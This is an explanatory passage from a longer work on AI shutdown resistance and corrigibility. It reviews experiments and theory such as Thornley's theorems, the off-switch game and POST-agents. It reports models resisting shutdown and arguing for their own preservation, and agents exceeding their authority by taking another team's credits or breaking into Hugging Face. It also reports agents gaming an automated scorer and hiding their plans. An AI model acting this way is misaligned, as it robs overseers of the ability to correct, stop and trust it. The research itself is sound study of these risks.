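The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not take it in any run.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied one condition at a time to find out which ones led models to take shortcuts. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it less often if it didn't help with the task. When the official procedure was blocked in the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from the other team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete.

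Telling the models that success was critical made no difference to how often they took shortcuts. We might have expected more shortcuts, because the museum example suggested that a more valuable job could outweigh a scruple of fixed strength. But a prompt may not change how much a model values a task, and nobody would have suffered if these tasks had failed.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for shutdown resistance. The model might have a drive to survive, be trying to complete its task, be unsure which instruction to follow, or be imitating what people and fictional machines do when threatened. More than one could be true, even of a single model.

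| Explanation | When we should expect resistance | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive to survive | Whenever the model expects to be shut down for good | The model accepts permanent shutdown once its work is done |
| Persistence with the task | While work remains, especially if there is no approved way to finish it | The model resists just as much after finishing |
| Ambiguous instructions | When it is unclear which instruction comes first | The model resists after a clear and genuine order |
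| Imitation | When the situation resembles a story or the model's role calls for it | The model resists just as much in dull settings and in any role |

Persistence with the task explains most of the results. It fits the behavior of the models that accepted shutdown after submitting their answers, and the effect of blocking the official procedure. In the bug-fixing tests, failures to stop rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, and more models said late in a recording that they had almost finished. But on the command-line jobs, failures peaked around the middle.

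Ambiguity explains much of the resistance in the maths test, but it can't explain why some models carried on after confirming that an order was genuine. It also doesn't easily explain the last 2% of Grok 4's resistance.

The evidence for a survival drive is harder to interpret. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that Palisade Research, which ran the maths test, saw more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. The models may have valued their survival, or they may have resisted only because they could not finish their task if they never ran again. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that adding what they call existential framing changed the rate of shortcuts by only half a percentage point.

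The version of the blackmail scenario without an explicit goal is probably the best evidence for a survival drive, because the model had no task to finish. The evidence is limited, though, because this test resembles a film more than the others do.

### Arguing for whichever role it has

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models for self-preservation by giving each one 1,000 decisions about whether to replace a software system with a slightly better one. Each model made every decision twice with the same performance figures, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. The test did not ask models about their feelings or give them anything to sabotage.

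A model that based its recommendation on performance alone would give the same answer whether it played the old system or its successor. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model opposed the upgrade as the old system but supported it as the successor. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 61%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. Models playing the old system often mentioned switching costs and proven reliability, but when playing the successor they dismissed the same costs as negligible.

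Migliarini and colleagues call this a self-preservation bias. But the same model argued for keeping the old system when it was cast as that system, and for replacing it when it was cast as the new one. A barrister does the same when she defends a client one week and prosecutes a similar case the next. Her arguments reflect her job, and we would learn little from them about whether she thinks the defendants are guilty.

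This makes the results fit better with imitation than with a survival drive in the underlying model. They may be no less worrying, because a company that puts a model in charge of its own replacement has given it one of these roles. The bias was strongest when the improvement was less than two percentage points and there was room for argument. Models that reasoned for longer were usually less biased. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reversed its recommendation in 70% of cases with little reasoning and in 38% with a lot.

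Some models have also protected other models. Fortune (2026) describes a study by University of California researchers, who call this behaviour peer preservation. A drive to survive would not explain it unless the model expected some benefit in return. The researchers suggest that models may have learned from human writing to protect loved ones, or even strangers. Other possible explanations they suggest are a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

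Models can learn this kind of attitude from training on text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports an experiment with models trained on short conversations in which an AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving. The AI's reasons include the working relationships and unfinished work that a shutdown would destroy. When tested in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, the models argued for their own preservation. In one transcript, the model argued against its shutdown but neither refused nor deceived anyone. The experiment doesn't establish that the models in the other experiments got the attitude from ordinary training.

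### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would give every model the same clear, verified order to stop. Researchers could then vary whether the task was complete, whether the shutdown was permanent, and whether the model was told that another system would finish the task equally well.

Suppose the museum's staff tell their cataloguing agent that a different program will take over its work and that they will delete the agent that night. An agent that cares only about the catalogue would then have no reason to object. If the agent believes the staff but still locks the off-button, neither ambiguity nor persistence explains its behaviour well. Lynch and colleagues tried something similar by telling models that their replacement had the same priorities, but some models did not believe it.

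Even if a model clearly resisted in this test, researchers could not tell whether it had a survival drive or was imitating one. To find out, they could repeat the test on a model trained without stories about rebellious machines. If the resistance disappeared, imitation was probably the cause. If it remained, the model might still have learned it from stories about people. Tice and colleagues have already removed most discussion of AI from the training text of small models, though they tested only how the models chose between written answers.

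How to fix the resistance depends on its cause. Clearer orders would help if the cause is ambiguity, and a reliable way to hand over unfinished work would help if it is persistence, but neither would do much about a model that wanted to survive for its own sake. In a small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Giving them an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18, as did reminding them of the policy.

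### Whether the models have stable goals

The theory of instrumental convergence is about agents with goals, and the off-button calculation used a fixed value for each outcome. A language model might not have such definite goals or values. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues claimed that language models do have coherent preferences. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 510, and found that a utility function could represent the choices and that larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences.

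Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, object that some utility function will fit almost any fixed set of choices. They think a better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a woman prefers a week by the sea to a new bicycle, she should still prefer it when the hotel is better. If she then chooses the bicycle, something is wrong with her preferences or with our account of them.

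Ajayi and colleagues took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from the least to the most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, asking the model 20 times about each pair. A set of seven versions passed against a particular alternative if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. This gave 3,000 results per model. Three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed at these rates:

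| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, which counts against the claim that coherence increases with scale. Reasoning helped all three.

The test is very strict, since a model fails if it chooses the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48%, even if its other choices are in perfect order. Seven different percentages put in a random order would pass only once in 5,040 attempts, so these models' choices are far from random. But a model that rejected all seven versions every time would also pass. Ajayi and colleagues left out the original list's statements about self-preservation and power-seeking, which already came in graded versions, so their results are evidence about the models' values in general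 rather than their attitude to shutdown.

An agent can resist a shutdown without having consistent preferences overall. The museum's agent could have inconsistent preferences about holidays and bicycles and still firmly prefer to finish the catalogue tonight. Most of the resistance in these experiments seems to be local in this way, since it concerns a task the model received a few minutes earlier. Incoherence is better evidence against a long-term plan, because an agent that keeps changing what it wants will have trouble pursuing one.

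Inconsistency is also a reason to distrust good behaviour. Ajayi and colleagues argue that we can't trust an agent if its choice in one situation doesn't predict its choice in a similar one. A model might accept a shutdown during a maths test and refuse one during a bug fix, without any consistent tendency either way. Qwen's failure rate with signatures was 0.9% on bug fixes and 11.7% on command-line jobs.

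### When agents exceeded their authorization

Experiments may mislead us because models suspect they are being tested, but companies have also reported agents breaking rules outside shutdown experiments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the tasks or appear to have completed them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

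The best-documented incident happened the following month, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents had been trying to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents coordinated the attack over several days. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains that the agents had found a way to cheat and then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept the results. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the attack became part of the agents' research into the scorer.

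On this account, the agents were trying to get a good score, not freedom, just as the dog that slipped its collar was trying to chase a cat. Their behaviour was still autonomy-seeking by the definition used here, because they left the environment that OpenAI had confined them to and tried to keep their plans secret.

The incident also counts against the idea that each agent was trying to preserve itself. Some agents described themselves as sacrificing their own success for the "swarm". One of them reasoned that it should obey the collective, tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make its own attempt fail. This is only weak evidence about survival, because failing a test is different from being deleted. But it is an example of agents putting the group's aim ahead of their own, which a test on a single agent would miss.

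GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost always stopped when Biyani and colleagues asked it to, took part in the attack. A model can be very good at obeying a direct order to stop and still do things nobody authorized when it gets no such order, and people can give the order only if they know what the model is doing.

The investigators' conclusions about motive are tentative. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and they admit in their report that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes one of them, Hjalmar Wijk, as saying that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week. METR has since called for companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and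 how training produced those motives.

### Whether the results generalize

Thorstad accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future systems probably will too. He rejects the further step to the claim that future systems would resist even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons for not drawing that conclusion from the maths test:

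1. Nobody would have come to any significant harm if a model had carried on with its maths.
2. It was a single study of a single task.
3. Once the instructions were stronger, the problem lay largely with Grok 4, one model out of thirteen and one that people already considered unusually risky.
4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the resistance in other models by making the request clearer.

The first reason is the most important. A person who ignores a librarian's request to leave at closing time would probably leave if a firefighter told them to. Similarly, being told to stop because it is about to kill people gives an AI a much better reason to stop than a message about the next maths problem does. This assumes that the AI cares about people's lives or wishes, and that it believes the warning.

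His second reason is now weaker, because Biyani et al. and Wiedermann-Möller et al. have since tested many more tasks and found resistance in more than one model and on more than one task. Their results still support him in part, because most models rarely resisted and some of the newest hardly ever did.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating means that some evidence exists but has serious limitations. It doesn't estimate how likely the behaviour is. They found no study whose results they could confidently extend to real use. They also suspect that their selection overrepresents striking results, because they chose studies partly for their influence, and experiments that find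 nothing attract less attention.

These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from a maths test. But a single clear case is enough to refute a guarantee that language models will not seek autonomy, even if the case was harmless and the model was unusual.

A counterexample refutes a guarantee only if it meets the guarantee's conditions. If someone guaranteed only that language models will accept shutdown when clearly ordered to, the original maths test would not refute it, because the models had conflicting instructions. Grok 4's 2% resistance rate under the strongest wording does seem to refute it, as do the models that refused or delayed after confirming that a request was genuine.

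A defender could narrow the promise further, to one model and one set of instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown in all 1,000 trials with Rajamanoharan and Nanda's clearest wording, so a promise about that model in that test has no known counterexample. The model could still resist on the next trial, and the promise would not cover its behavior during a different task.

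## Designing agents that accept being switched off

In the maths test, clear instructions stopped most models from resisting shutdown, but an instruction works only if the model gives it enough weight. Some researchers would rather give agents preferences that lead them to accept shutdown whatever their other goals are.

The disposition to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown by one's creators is called *corrigibility*. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem of designing for it in 2015. As Thorstad summarises their conditions, a corrigible agent would:

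1. tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them
3. tend to repair safety measures, such as off-buttons, if they break
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

An agent could meet the first condition, not resisting shutdown, and still fail the others. Suppose a museum's cataloguing agent never resists its off-button. If a mouse chewed through the button's wire, the agent might notice the damage and keep working on the photographs without telling anyone. It might also write a helper program that no button can switch off.

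In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) sets the narrower task of designing a powerful agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero doesn't pose a problem because it doesn't know about the button and couldn't interfere with it anyway. The difficulty begins with agents that know about the button and can interfere with it. Competence matters because some developers would choose a useful agent over one that only shuts down reliably.

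### Thornley's theorem

Thornley considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. The museum's agent expected a 50% chance of a press if it left the button alone and 10% if it locked the button. We can add a third option, setting off a false fire alarm, which raises the chance to 90%. Each choice changes only the probability of a press, not what would happen if the staff did or did not press the button.

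The theorem has six assumptions:

- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
- *Backward Induction*: the agent thinks at least one step ahead and judges an action by what it predicts will follow.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
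- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Better Chances*: the agent prefers A to B if and only if it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

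Thornley proves that an agent of this kind will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers carrying on, and to cause it if it prefers stopping. In the museum, locking the button raises the chance of carrying on from 50% to 90%. The agent doesn't mind having tampered, so the two options differ only in that chance, and by Better Chances it locks the button. The earlier calculation reached the same result using values of 10 and 4. The theorem doesn't require such numbers, so it also covers agents that no utility function describes.

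An agent with no preference between continuing and stopping would escape this result. Thornley's second theorem shows why such an agent is hard to build if its preferences are also *complete*, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, an agent that discovers facts might have a short life or a long one, and discover between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that same long life. It can therefore be indifferent between any given long life and at most one short life. This means it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one, and each of those preferences could give it a reason to tamper with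 the button.

The first theorem assumes that tampering takes no time or effort, but in practice it takes both. The third theorem shows that this won't deter a patient agent. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering tomorrow's 101. A more patient agent would give up more. Developers could make their agents impatient, but an agent that neglects the future is less useful.

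These results bear directly on whether anyone could offer a guarantee. Thornley points out that to be sure an agent won't tamper with the button, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. The main proposals do so, or avoid the theorems, in different ways:

| Design | How it relates to the theorems |
| --- | --- |
| Agents with a trained aversion to tampering | They violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation |
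| Agents that receive compensation for shutdown | They violate Option Set Independence |
| Agents with no preference between lives of different lengths | They violate Completeness |
| Impatient agents | They lack the patience that the third theorem assumes |
| Agents unsure what people want | They can satisfy all six assumptions, but tampering changes more than the probability of a press |
| Agents that want to be shut down | They can satisfy all six assumptions, so the first theorem predicts that they will try to cause the press |

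### Aversion and compensation

The most obvious design is an agent that dislikes tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in this design. Developers could penalise an agent in training whenever it blocks someone's path to the button, until it stops doing so. But it could still hide its behaviour, make threats, build a decoy button or ask another agent to do the blocking. The developers could train against each of these, but the agent might learn only a list of forbidden tricks and later find one that isn't on it. Its aversion might also be too weak. An agent could pass every test and then tamper with the button for an opportunity far more valuable than any in its training, just as the museum agent's scruple failed when the job became more important.

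Armstrong proposed compensating the agent instead. The museum's agent values a full night's work at 10 and an interrupted one at 4. If its utility function adds 6 whenever the staff press the button, it expects 10 whether or not they press it, so it won't lock the button if doing so takes even slight effort. Because the compensation has to change with the agent's prospects, the agent's preferences depend on its options. An agent indifferent to the press has no reason to keep the button working, and Thornley notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents would fail to be shutdownable.

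### Thorstad's dog

Thorstad argues that the first theorem leaves out the preferences that matter most, because it concerns what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but if Thorstad asks him to drop it, the dog would rather drop it.

In Thorstad's version, people can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request may lead the agent to expect a bad outcome if it carries on, because it suggests that something has gone wrong. If the agent cares about people's wishes, it will also no longer be indifferent to tampering, because tampering would now defy them. Neither effect requires developers to train a special aversion to touching buttons.

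This explains well why an agent might obey a request, but the agent can also act before anyone makes one. A dog that expects to hear "drop it" may take its prize behind a hedge, and the museum's agent might hide a mistake that would lead the staff to press the button. An agent that cared enough about people's wishes wouldn't hide the mistake, but its developers would then have solved much of the original problem by other means.

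Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but replies that they would have to care remarkably little about human preferences to destroy humanity after an emphatic warning. He compares them to his dog, which disobeys him but won't eat him. Like his earlier arguments about catastrophe, this one is less reassuring about a locked button or a hidden mistake.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

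*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that treats its off switch as a source of information. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the museum's agent wants to delete what look like duplicate photographs. It thinks there is a 60% chance that they are duplicates, in which case deleting them is worth 10 to the staff. Otherwise they are originals, and deleting them is worth −20. If the staff never make mistakes, the agent's options are worth:

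- deleting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- proposing the deletion and waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent waits, because the staff will stop the deletion only when it would do harm. If a loose wire switched the agent off at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1. So the agent gains from the button only because the staff's decision depends on whether the photographs are duplicates.

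Thornley's first theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that tampering changes only the probability that the shutdown button is pressed. Here, tampering also changes the outcome the agent can expect if it carries on, because a deletion is more likely to be a good one if the staff have had the chance to stop it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide whether to switch it off. It does strictly better if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad for her. It also has no reason to switch itself off, so it can still be useful.

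Now suppose the agent is 95% sure the photographs are duplicates, and the staff make the wrong decision 10% of the time. Deleting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5. If the agent waits, the staff will approve 90% of good deletions and 10% of bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.1 × (−20) = 8.45. The agent no longer defers to the staff, because deleting at once is worth slightly more.

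As an agent learns more about what people want and becomes more confident, it tolerates fewer human errors. At 95% confidence, it will defer to staff only if they make mistakes less than about 9.5% of the time. At 99%, the limit falls to about 2%. An agent that is completely certain will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the value of its plan follows a bell curve:

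Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is what the robot gains by waiting instead of taking its next best option. Its belief has mean μ and variance σ², which measures its uncertainty. E[π′] is, roughly, how strongly the human's approval depends on whether the plan is good, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her judgement, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

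Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. However, an overconfident agent might wrongly decide that its owners, like the toddler, should not be able to switch it off. Under the formula, it would then ignore them even though they were right.

Making the agent as unsure as possible doesn't solve this, because an agent that is less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss is greater if it has many actions to choose from. The game also leaves out the time that waiting may take. At 95% confidence and with staff who never make mistakes, waiting is worth 9.5 and acting 8.5, so the agent will act if the delay reduces the value of waiting by more than 1. Finally, the game assumes that the human's decision is the agent's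 only source of information about what she wants. With another source, the agent might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that, if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

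Private information makes it harder to predict whether an agent will wait for human approval. An agent that knows a deletion is safe may gain nothing by consulting staff who can't tell and would stop it as a precaution. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that giving more information to either the human or the agent can make the agent wait more or less, even under idealised assumptions.

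The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an uncertain agent might still not defer, for two reasons. First, it might not value learning. The result for rational humans resembles a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but that theorem assumes the agent maximises expected utility. An agent that makes decisions differently may turn free information down. Second, an agent that does value learning may not be certain to learn what people actually want. For example, if a night guard presses the museum's button because the computer's fan is noisy, the agent learns nothing about the photographs.

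The design gives an agent a reason to accept shutdown, but that reason depends on the agent's beliefs. To rely on it, people would need to know how confident the agent was about what they wanted, how reliable it thought they were, and whether it was trying to do what they wanted. If it had learned a slightly different goal, such as winning their approval, that reason would no longer protect them.

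### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents whose willingness to shut down doesn't depend on what they think people want. "POST" stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is a complete sequence of events and actions. A POST-agent that discovers facts would prefer discovering five facts to four in lives of the same length, but would have no preference between a short life and a long one, however many facts it discovered in each.

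This lack of preference is different from indifference. If a woman is indifferent between two identical coins, a small bonus for taking the left one will make her prefer it. But if she can't choose between becoming a doctor and a violinist, a £10 bonus for choosing medicine probably won't make her prefer medicine. Thornley calls the second case a *preferential gap*. An agent with such gaps violates Completeness, so it can lack a preference in all 36 pairs of short and long lives instead of at most six.

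Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies what he calls *Neutrality+*. The agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. In the museum, suppose locking the button takes time that would have been worth 0.5:

| | Staff stop the agent early | Agent runs all night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the button alone | 4 | 10 |
| Locks the button | 3.5 | 9.5 |

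An ordinary agent would lock the button, because that makes the right-hand column more likely. With the earlier probabilities, locking is worth 9.4 − 0.5 = 8.9 and leaving the button alone is worth 7. A neutral agent compares the rows within each column. Locking is worse by 0.5 in both, so the agent leaves the button alone, and it would do the same if the catalogue were a thousand times more valuable. In this respect the rule is more reliable than a fixed aversion to locking the button, which a large enough gain would outweigh.

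However, the rule works only if tampering has some drawback. If locking the button took no effort, the agent would have no reason to do it or to avoid it. The rule also doesn't remove reasons to seek autonomy that are unrelated to running for longer. If the agent could work faster on a server outside the museum's control, it might move there without permission, because it would catalogue more photographs however long it ran. If the staff tried to retrain it to write publicity while it kept running, it could have a reason to resist, because it still prefers a night of cataloguing to an equally long night of other work.

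The staff could deal with the second problem by shutting the agent down before changing anything, but the agent would still have no reason to repair the wire the mouse chewed. So the design addresses Thornley's narrow problem better than it meets the four conditions of corrigibility.

Agents with preferential gaps could also make foolish sequences of choices. Suppose an agent expects a short life with three facts. It has no preference between that and a long life with one fact, so it might swap. It also has no preference between the long life and a short life with two facts, so it might swap again, losing a fact without gaining anything. The agent could avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already passed up, but it would need to remember its earlier options.

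### Training and its cost

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) try to produce such preferences in reinforcement-learning agents and language models. Their method penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent does best if it chooses a length at random and then pursues its goal as well as it can at that length.

Thorstad describes Cullen and colleagues' tests in *gridworlds*, small grids of squares on which an agent moves to collect coins. The agent can delay the end of the game by moving onto a button. Cullen and colleagues score its *Neutrality* by how evenly it chooses between different game lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. They score *Usefulness*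 by comparing the coins the agent collects with the most it could expect in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

This is encouraging evidence that training can produce the pattern, but an agent in a grid has few ways to resist shutdown. It can't mislead anyone or copy itself to another machine. The score also measures how evenly the agent chooses, and an agent could choose evenly in the situations where it was trained and still have a preference in others.

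Thorstad mainly objects to what he calls the safety tax, the performance that developers give up to make a system safer. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press the button and collect two in a longer one. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects two, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5. The neutral agent would still have a perfect Usefulness score, because it collects as many coins as possible at each game length. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

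Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he is going to be jailed, he will be better off keeping the money. The man overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. The neutral agent likewise overlooks that its actions affect how long it will run.

A supporter could answer that this is the point of the design, since an office that decides when its software runs doesn't need the software to extend its own hours. The loss matters more when the agent is supposed to keep itself running. For example, a neutral robot might not spend time recharging its battery, even if its owner would want it to. How serious the loss is depends on how often useful work requires that kind of upkeep.

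*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines preferential gaps with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. It adds an explicit shutdown instruction to a model in which an AI assists a human. Among other things, it requires that once people have given the instruction, the agent always has an option it prefers to blocking the shutdown. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one value to outweigh any amount of a lesser one. An agent that gave this priority to not blocking shutdown would stick to it however valuable its other work became, but it may also sacrifice a great deal of useful work to serve that priority slightly better.

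### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an agent the single final goal of being shut down. Such an agent has no reason to preserve itself for long. They also see the goal as a tripwire. If the agent became capable enough to reach its off-button, it would switch itself off, alerting its developers that it had become dangerous.

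It can be difficult to get any work out of an agent designed to accept being switched off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model in which an agent receives negative rewards in every state except shutdown, where the reward is zero. That agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

Developers could keep the button out of the agent's reach and press it only when the agent has finished a job. The museum's agent would then complete the catalogue so that the staff would shut it down. This might make it productive, but its good behaviour would depend on the staff controlling the button. A more capable agent might need a stronger barrier to keep it from the button, and developers might have to stop using such an agent for the hardest jobs once no barrier was strong enough.

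Soares and colleagues also raised the problem that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down. If the museum's agent learns that the staff switch it off whenever it corrupts a file, corrupting a file may be much quicker than finishing the catalogue. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the proposal can overcome this problem. Whether it can in a particular case depends on whether causing trouble is the easiest way for the agent to get switched off. An agent that could get a quick shutdown only by frightening people might do a lot of damage before they switched it off.

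The exact wording of the goal matters too. An agent that wants only to be shut down once has achieved its goal when somebody presses the button, but one that wants to stay off for ever has a reason to stop people from restarting it, and might take precautions beforehand. These precautions could reduce its creators' ability to direct it, and the agent would be seeking autonomy even though it did not want to survive.

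### Which minds the designs suit

These designs require builders who can decide what the mind prefers and some way to verify that training has produced those preferences, but they don't require a mind that lacks human drives by nature.

The off-switch game suits agents whose designers can write down a goal and a way of handling uncertainty. Many people are unsure what others want, but few make satisfying others their only goal, so an emulation of an ordinary person would not reason like the robot in the game. A language model can correctly explain the robot's reasoning and still not act on it.

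Thornley's proposal requires only that training can shape preferences between trajectories, so developers could try it on several kinds of system. Evolved animals and faithful emulations are poor candidates because most of them would already prefer a longer life. If a language model had learned the same preference, developers would have to remove it without damaging the model's other abilities.

Goldstein and Robinson think developers could use reinforcement learning to produce a shutdown-seeking agent. Seeking shutdown may be a riskier goal for language models. If Marks and colleagues are right that training mostly shapes a character, a model that learned to want shutdown might portray someone in despair and take on other traits that such characters have in fiction. Some of these unintended traits could be dangerous.

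There may also be a moral reason not to build some of these agents. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that if AI systems come to have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake, creating them as willing servants would wrongly impair their autonomy. By "autonomy" he means governing oneself, not operational autonomy or autonomy-seeking. He objects even to creating servants that enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. Such a servant would want to vacuum only because some human wanted a clean room, and its makers would have shown disrespect by directing its whole will toward their own wishes. Bales distinguishes these servants from Labradors, which people have bred to enjoy retrieving, because a Labrador has many desires of its own and often wants to fetch more than its owner would like. His argument relies on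 disputed theories of autonomy, and he worries that he may be applying human standards to minds that don't share them. The argument applies most directly to the robot in the off-switch game, which wants only what a human wants, but he thinks much of it also applies to systems that simply want to do useful chores.

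## Whether the absence of autonomy-seeking can be proved or tested

A developer who chooses one of these designs must still check whether the finished system has the intended preferences. Suppose the museum buys a cataloguing agent from a company that guarantees it will never seek autonomy. The company could support this claim by proving it mathematically from the agent's program, providing test records, or examining the agent's internal workings. Only a proof could cover every case, and some researchers argue that the theory of computation makes such a proof impossible.

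### Rice's theorem

No program can read the code of every other program and always report correctly whether it will ever lock the off-button. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker reports. The program would lock the button if the checker reported that it never would, and would leave the button alone if the checker reported that it would lock it, so the checker would be wrong in both cases.

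Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises this result. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*. The theorem applies only to what programs do, not how they are written, so a checker can still easily tell whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

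*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It describes a program that runs another program, T, and then harms people, so it does harm only if T finishes. A procedure that could always identify harmful programs could therefore also tell whether any given T finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

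The argument also works if we replace harming people with locking an off-button. For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To know whether the button would ever be locked, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input. They conclude that total containment is impossible and that people would at best have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

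### Programs built to be provable

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk disagreed in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Developers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

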